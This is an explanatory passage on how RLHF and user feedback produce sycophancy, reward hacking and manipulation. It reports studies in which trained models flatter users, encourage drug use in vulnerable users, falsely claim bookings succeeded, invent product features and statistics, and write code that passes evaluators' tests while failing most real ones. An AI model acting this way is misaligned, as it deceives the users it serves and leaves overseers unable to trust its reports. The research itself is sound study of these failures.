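Reinforcement learning can amplify agreement only if the starting model already sometimes agrees with mistaken users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how sycophantic three open models were after each training stage. One test, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user argues with it. Another, by Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model sides with the user's opinions, and a neutral model would score 50%. A third, ELEPHANT, measures whether a model protects the user's self-image, for example by avoiding direct advice or accepting a doubtful premise.

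| Test and model | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
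| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered sycophancy in most of the others, so the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Learning to imitate written answers had a far larger effect on ELEPHANT, adding 27 to 35 points. The biggest late increase, OLMo's rise from 81.8% to 93.5% on opinions, came during reinforcement learning with verifiers, after preference training had finished.

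These results are strong evidence that most of the sycophancy in these models came from somewhere other than preference training. They are compatible with the theorem, which predicts an increase in sycophancy only when the reward favours agreement. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three models' preference data, the preferred responses were on average closer than the rejected ones to a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. The data therefore leaned towards agreement, but apparently not strongly enough to cause a consistent increase.

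The study can't fully rule out human preferences as a source of the sycophancy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Larger models wrote many of the answers used in the imitation stage, and those models had been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from people's ratings. All three models are small, and they learned from fixed sets of comparisons using DPO or a similar method. This is quite different from OpenAI's approach of adding a reward for live users' approval.

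Automated judges can also introduce the bias without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 updates, it endorsed claims inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that played down those values. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Replacing users with a language model therefore helps only if the model's instructions distinguish being kind from agreeing.

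### Sycophancy in current models

Sycophancy persisted after OpenAI's rollback. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent 102 models from 17 companies messages from someone leaning one way on a decision. The models included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model, on average, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance has shown no clear trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found no steady improvement in Google's Gemini models either. Their average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

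Scores from different tests aren't interchangeable. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user phrases a belief as a question rather than a statement. It also cites a concern that researchers typically rely on automated judges without checking whether people would also call the behaviour sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann did check their automated judge against human ratings, and the two correlated strongly. But their result doesn't mean that current models are as bad as the withdrawn GPT-4o, because giving more arguments on one side is a much milder fault than endorsing a delusion.

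A model can also become more sycophantic after training because of what the company puts in its context. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user just before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. A long passage of unrelated analytical text slightly reduced such agreement, so the extra length wasn't the cause. The result makes it more plausible that memory contributed to GPT-4o's behaviour.

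### What flattery does to users, and whether they want it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did when answering the same kinds of request for advice. The models also endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong. The Decoder describes one case where someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

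Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also rated sycophantic responses as better, trusted them more and were more inclined to use the same model again. In one experiment with written scenarios, sycophantic replies in a neutral, machine-like tone did not do measurably less harm than those in a warm, human-like tone, so removing gushing language while keeping the agreement probably wouldn't help much.

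Conlon and Schwardmann found a more reassuring effect on choices. They gave about 1,500 people decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to invest in shares. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

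This is probably because even slanted advice contained useful information, and people allowed for the slant. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, with 77% of its arguments on the user's side, had no clear effect on the gap. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of chatbot rather than a chatbot and no advice, so these results don't contradict theirs. People also have a personal reason to want to be right in a quarrel, which they may not have when investing a few dollars.

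The two studies seem to disagree more directly about what users like. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. But their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, whereas Cheng and colleagues' comparison model often told users they were wrong. So people may like some validation but tire of too much.

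If so, training on approval should stop encouraging flattery at the point where it begins to annoy people, provided the reward accurately reflects their annoyance. A reward model trained on ordinary chats may have seen too little extreme flattery to learn where that point lies, and could keep scoring greater agreement higher. Even an accurate record of users' reactions would miss some of the harm. For example, a user who has quarrelled with someone may well press thumbs-up after a chat convinces them that they owe no apology, but the other person can't rate the chat.

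## What happens when a model learns to win the feedback?

Flattery is one of several ways a model can earn an undeservedly high reward. Meta's model said goodbye early, and Cursor's coding agent made broken tool calls.

Such failures tend to get worse with more optimisation. At first, training a model to earn more of an imperfect reward also improves its responses. Later, their quality levels off and then falls, while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

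### Measuring the rise and fall

Plotting this curve means measuring true quality at many points, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion weights from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained much smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model against the small reward models and tracked the gold reward.

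Two formulas fitted the results, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning with PPO:

R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

R is the gain in gold reward, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. A larger α means that quality rises faster at first, and a larger β means that over-optimisation drags it down sooner. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula for reinforcement learning gives:

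| KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 148 | about 0 |
| 225 | −1.25 |

The gain peaks where its slope, α − β − β·log d, is zero, which is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Here that is about 4.5, or a KL divergence of 20. At a divergence of 148 the gain is gone, and beyond that the model is worse than when training began. The small reward model's own score would rise throughout.

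Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could improve further before its quality fell. Larger language models started from a higher level and gained less from the optimisation, but their quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of smaller models.

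DPO can also be overoptimized, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of the gold reward.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward can't explain the fall. Suppose the measured reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average will then have a true quality 1 point above average, on average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but choosing higher-scoring responses still gives better ones, however far the optimisation goes.

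Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If the longer answers in its training data were always better, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then pushes the language model towards answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea to define reward hacking. The measured reward must correlate with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour, and optimising it must leave the model worse than it was at the start. The model in the table is over-optimised from a KL divergence of 20, but it meets this definition of reward hacking only from about 148.

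One remedy is to collect new feedback as the model changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, and training a new reward model for each, adds β·d·log k to the final gold reward. In the example, two rounds would raise the gain at a divergence of 64 from 1.35 to about 3.6. They derived this estimate from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it, but it supports Cursor's practice of retraining on reactions to the latest version.

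More feedback of the same kind helps much less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit, so a company with little data gains nothing by letting the model move further. If the gain were exactly proportional to this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

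Experiments with a 70-billion-weight gold model fitted this pattern closely. A formula using log M instead of the square root of log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but formulas that grow faster than log M fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues selected among responses already sampled and didn't train a language model, so real training may behave differently.

### When a KL penalty helps

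A KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked no better than stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later experiments suggest that the benefit depends on how easily the model can fool the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. In some runs a fixed rule checked the answer. In others a language model with 1.5 billion weights judged it, and this judge had the correct answer in its prompt. The table shows accuracy on new problems:

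| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion weights, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion weights, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion weights, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Ackermann and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, models learned to raise the judge's scores sharply by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, while accuracy collapsed. The penalty discouraged these tricks because the starting model rarely produced them. With the rule, there was much less to exploit, and the penalty mostly limited useful learning.

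The gradient penalty, which did best in every row, discourages the model from settling where a small change in its weights would change the reward sharply, because such narrow peaks are often flaws in the reward. It lets the model move far from where it started, but it doesn't protect against a reward that is wrong over a broad range of responses.

A KL penalty can also preserve reward hacks that the model started with. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case where training was already making these hacks rarer. A strong KL penalty pulled the model back towards its original mix of sound and hacked answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

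In theory, the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward contains rare but enormous errors. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in 10 million responses, and a flaw in the reward gives it a score of 10,000. A model that writes it once in 1,000 responses scores 10 points higher on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.008. If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average reward by at most 0.13 points.

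Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Errors in the reward are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. In that case, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, without being any better than it. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a policy. When the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving the results. The two reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

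Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which is based on the average of the ratio π/π0 rather than the average of its logarithm, as in KL. In the nonsense example, the ratio is 10,000 and the chi-squared divergence is about 10, more than a thousand times the KL divergence, so rare exploits incur a much larger penalty. In tests that included a chatbot and simulations of traffic and blood sugar control, the chi-squared penalty often gave a higher true reward and was less sensitive to the weight it was given.

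All these penalties limit what a model can do with a faulty reward, but they don't repair the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about the KL penalty.

### Learning to manipulate users

When people supply the reward, a model can raise it by influencing them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users, played by other language models. The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to the users, and the researchers trained it towards responses users rated highly and away from those they rated badly.

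The conversations covered four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
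| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The model behaved well at first in nearly all of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, including a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, learned similar behaviour.

In these runs every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is implausible for the therapy-style chats. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that setting with a mix of users, most of whom preferred honest advice. Each conversation began with background that hinted at whether the user was independent or easily led. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them such replies and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

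The formula for the ideal policy applies to each conversation separately, so a model can learn to treat vulnerable users differently even if they are only 2% of users. Suppose encouraging drug use earns a reward of 1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else. If the model couldn't tell them apart, encouragement would earn an average of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and training would suppress it. If the conversation contains a clue that the user is vulnerable, the most rewarding policy is to encourage the vulnerable users and warn the others. A smaller vulnerable group gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but it doesn't change which policy earns the most.

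Average scores can easily miss a model that harms only vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, such a model would misbehave in only 2% of ordinary conversations, even if it harmed every one of those users. It might never misbehave on a benchmark, because the questions lack the clue that a user is vulnerable. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and it scored no differently from the original. Most models trained entirely on vulnerable users didn't score much worse either. The manipulative model would even win an A/B test based on ratings.

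### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training. Even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in the therapy-style chats. The models still scored better on the benchmarks, so a company relying on those scores might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but no version of the filter worked well in all of them. In the therapy-style and political chats, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted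 to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less reliable at flagging this as harmful.

The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning. When the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it almost always justified a harmful reply as good for the user.

### Would real users have the same effect?

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users liked, so their experiments can't show how many real people would reward harmful replies. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. They claim that at least a small minority of real users reward such replies, and that training can find them.

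Real feedback is also much scarcer than in the experiments. At the rate of hearts on Meta AI, a group making up 2% of users would supply about 20 hearts per million responses, which may be too few for the model to learn to treat that group differently. But a company that serves billions of responses would collect tens of thousands of hearts from the group, and a memory feature could provide much better clues about each user than a few lines of background. The experiments are good evidence that the incentive exists and that ordinary training can teach a model to act on it, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in products.

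Paid annotators are harder to target, since the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

### Errors that the judge can't see

The most common weakness is that people can't check everything. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested its effects with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The tasks were programming problems and two-option questions about long passages, all with known answers. Evaluators had ten minutes for each program and three for each question, and earned more for judging correctly.

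The researchers trained three models, each with a different reward. For the reading questions, one reward came from a model trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and another from a model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study. The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

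| Reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't trying less hard.

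The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They contradicted themselves less, invented statistics and picked misleading quotations. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's own tests but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set, and its mistake was easy to spot.

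When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment used small models, with 7 billion weights, and gave evaluators a difficult job. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators were already wrong over 40% of the time before training. People with more time or better tools might do better. But someone who asks a chatbot about a long document usually hasn't read it either, and many users spend less than three minutes on an answer.

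Even a reward model that predicted the evaluators perfectly would reward wrong answers that look right to them. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out the gap between people's judgements and what they want, because the gold model's score was defined as the truth.

### Asking again after the consequences

A user who can't check an answer when they get it may still find out later whether it was right. Someone who buys a television because a chatbot said it had 8K resolution will learn the truth when they plug it in, but they may already have given the answer a thumbs-up.

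In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop to study this. The chatbot could see each product's features, while the customers, played by another language model, saw only the price and had to ask about the rest. As the chatbot trained on ratings from the end of each chat, satisfaction rose steadily, but the customers' purchases suited them less and less.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, measured how training changed the chatbot's claims. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the chatbot claimed the feature was there in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When its information didn't mention the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Its answers to multiple-choice questions about the products changed less than what it told customers. It seems to have kept much of its knowledge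 but stopped relying on it when talking to them.

*RLHS* addresses this problem by having the customer rate the chat only after seeing how the purchase turned out. A language model simulates what the customer buys and the result. The simulation may be wrong about the result, but the chatbot can't improve the result by making false claims, so making them doesn't raise its rating.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service once before and once after learning whether their purchase met their needs:

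| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings couldn't tell the two chatbots apart, although one left people with much worse purchases.

The shop was an easy case because one fact decided whether a purchase was good, and buyers always learned that fact. Advice about a career or a medical symptom may take years to prove right or wrong, and many other things affect the outcome. Even in the shop, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they would not have known to blame a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase.

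Waiting for real outcomes would also be slow. If Cursor waited a month to see whether code caused problems, it would have replaced the model many times on its five-hour cycle before the feedback arrived. Fewer users would respond, and the company would have to track what they did after the chat, which raises privacy questions. Simulation avoids the delay and doesn't expose people to bad advice just to see what happens. But it works only if the simulating model can predict the consequences well enough. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when causes and effects are complicated.

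### Bad habits that spread

A model that learns to exploit one kind of feedback may also behave worse elsewhere. Williams and colleagues found that manipulation learned on one topic consistently carried over to other topics in the same setting, and often to different settings.

The shop chatbots provide some evidence that the effects of training carry over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained them only on shopping conversations, then gave them general tests of truthfulness, sycophancy and privacy. Training on immediate ratings raised the model's sycophancy score from 68.5% to 70.0% and lowered its refusal rate for requests that threatened someone's privacy from 62% to 58%. Training on ratings given after the outcome lowered sycophancy to 66.7% and raised refusals to 71%.

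The harmful changes are small, and the paper gives no error margins for them. They are also hard to reconcile with the fact that the manipulative models passed standard benchmarks unnoticed. A learned habit may spread to situations like those in training without showing up in a general test. A company looking for such habits would therefore do better to examine conversations like those it trained on, including those with its most vulnerable users.

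## Which other flaws does a model take over from its data?

Flattery and reward hacking come from what people reward. A model also has flaws from its pretraining, and feedback corrects only those that affect its rewards. Other flaws depend on which users respond, how raters work, and what earlier models wrote.

### Biases from pretraining

Suppose a starting model writes the nurse in its stories as a woman nine times out of ten. If users like the stories equally either way, both versions get the same reward, and the reweighting formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The trained model will still write the nurse as a woman nine times out of ten, however much feedback the company collects.

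*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). It used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy", and measured the share of pairs in which the model assigned the stereotype a higher probability. In an OLMo 2 model with a billion weights, this share rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed roughly level through imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning, although a few kinds of bias shifted slightly. The model tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when the stereotype's words appeared together more often in the pretraining text.

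Swapping the fine-tuning data between models gives a similar result. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two models on their own and each other's instruction data, then tested them for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

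Feedback may change how a model describes a group without changing subtler associations. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, then measured which personality traits it associated with each. The model linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English. Three methods of preference training left that pattern largely unchanged, while the model's associations with named racial groups changed more. The training used Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, in which annotators probably seldom had to judge how a model treats a dialect.

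Pretraining text about AI can have lasting effects too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and gave one of them extra documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of its pretraining text. All the models then had the same fine-tuning and preference training. The researchers tested them on scenarios with a safe option and a harmful one, such as deceiving the model's developers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful option 34% of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time.

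The safety examples in the shared training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, so they hardly tested the behaviour in those scenarios. But a third model, trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI, ended up choosing the harmful option less often than the ordinary model did, so models don't simply copy the AI behaviour described in their training data.

### Reward models inherit biases too

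A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it has its own pretraining history. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same comparisons, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variants of "Freedom".

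The researchers then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed only during the first third of training. About 100,000 comparisons from another dataset largely closed it, but the same number didn't close the gap between a Qwen reward model and either of the others. The test covers only very short answers, but it suggests that pretraining can influence the result in two ways, by supplying the responses and by affecting how the reward model scores them.

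Training can also make a model's factual errors harder to spot. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It reports about 50 high-confidence errors for the base version of Qwen3-8B and 1,768 for the trained one. The base models were often wrong too, but they usually gave their wrong answers a low probability. Software that uses those probabilities to flag doubtful answers would therefore miss many more errors after training.

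### Traits hidden in model-written data

Companies also train models on answers and judgements from other models. Removing objectionable text from this data may not remove every unwanted influence. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.

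The researchers discarded any output that contained anything else and trained a student model on the remaining lists. The student was then more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

The original explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. An instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. Training the student to produce those numbers moves its weights in roughly the teacher's direction, which also affects its answers about animals.

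Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found that it peaked at certain LoRA adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also tested whether a preference could pass between different models. They counted a transfer when the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any comparison student whose teacher had no such preference:

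| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared weights therefore aren't necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without them. Part of the signal is how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference.

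A judge model can pass on a preference through its scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write invented words or numbers, and trained them with GRPO on scores from a judge with a favourite animal. They established that the preference transferred in 17 of 48 experiments. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by a few per cent, and in several cases the student's choices hardly changed. The judges were copies of the student's own base model, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of a different model family. But when they used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies reached the student's answers.

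### The users who don't respond

Most users never give feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites response rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models, with some groups of requests drawing 10 to 30 times as much feedback as others.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 aren't. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones press a feedback button, the company gets 8 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs. Approval appears to be 29% when it is 80%. Collecting the same kind of feedback from a million users would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 29%.

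Counting silence as disapproval doesn't solve this. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with a response but doesn't copy it. Some good responses also get less feedback than others. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to the clarifying question before it. Models trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over useful questions.

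A company can partly correct for uneven feedback by estimating approval separately for each kind of request, then weighting the estimates by how common each kind is. If coding makes up half of all requests but a tenth of the feedback, each coding rating then counts for more. The weighting doesn't help when satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same kind of request respond at different rates, as in the example above. To correct for that, the company needs to estimate those rates, perhaps by asking a random sample of users for a rating and following up with those who don't respond.

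### One reward for people who disagree

Even if everyone responded, a single reward would have to combine the preferences of people who want different things. Suppose 80% of the users who ask for an oven temperature mildly prefer a bare number, choosing it over an explained answer 70% of the time. The other 20% are learning to cook and choose the explanation 95% of the time. Users then choose the bare number in 57% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05).

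Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives the bare number a reward advantage of 0.28. If the starting model gives each kind of answer half the time, training at η = 10 raises the share of bare numbers to 94%. The learners then get an explanation only 6% of the time, although they strongly prefer one and most other users mildly prefer the bare number.

Unequal response rates can reverse the result. If the learners were five times as likely as other users to give feedback, they would supply 56% of it. The bare number would then win only 34% of the comparisons, so training would favour giving everyone explanations.

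Personalised rewards avoid this conflict. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) train one model to summarise each user's preferences and past conversations, and a reward model to score responses using that summary. This improved the reward model's accuracy by 11 to 77% over the standard Bradley-Terry approach. When they gave GPT-4o the summaries, its responses won 72% of comparisons with its default ones.

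But averaging sometimes protects people. In the earlier drug example, encouragement had a negative average reward because most users disliked it, but a reward fitted only to the vulnerable users would favour it. In experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models were also more likely to agree inappropriately when given descriptions of users. Users can at least read and correct a written summary of what the system has inferred about them, but someone who enjoys flattery may not see anything to correct.

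### Raters under strain

Paid annotators rate whatever the company assigns them, so missing feedback is less of a problem, but their working conditions may still affect their judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional support.

In one illustration, raters under strain make a fifth of all comparisons, and the strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by 15 percentage points. This raises the comforting reply's overall share by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. The resulting reward gap of about 0.12 multiplies the odds of a comforting reply by 3.3 at η = 10. Averaging wouldn't remove this shift, just as it wouldn't remove the taste for agreement. Testing the reward model on other raters wouldn't reveal it either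 if they worked under the same conditions.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this idea but analyse no real ratings. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced disturbing material, high workloads and little support. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. Their planned pilot would use 200 prompts to look for the comforting style in three versions of Tülu 3. It could show whether their measurements work, but not whether raters' stress caused the style. Testing for a cause would require records of raters' work over time, or an experiment that varied their conditions.

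Pay and deadlines may also matter. A rater who has to work quickly has reason to rely on features that are easy to see. Lambert notes that length, formatting and the opening words of a response can sway preferences and pass into the final model. A bonus for accuracy doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since evaluators in the experiment on misleading answers were offered one and still made many mistakes.

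### Deliberately false feedback

Some people may give false feedback on purpose, for instance to make a chatbot recommend their product. Low response rates make this easier. If 10,000 people ask about a product and 0.1% of them react, the chatbot's developer gets ten genuine reactions, so someone with 30 accounts could supply three-quarters of the total.

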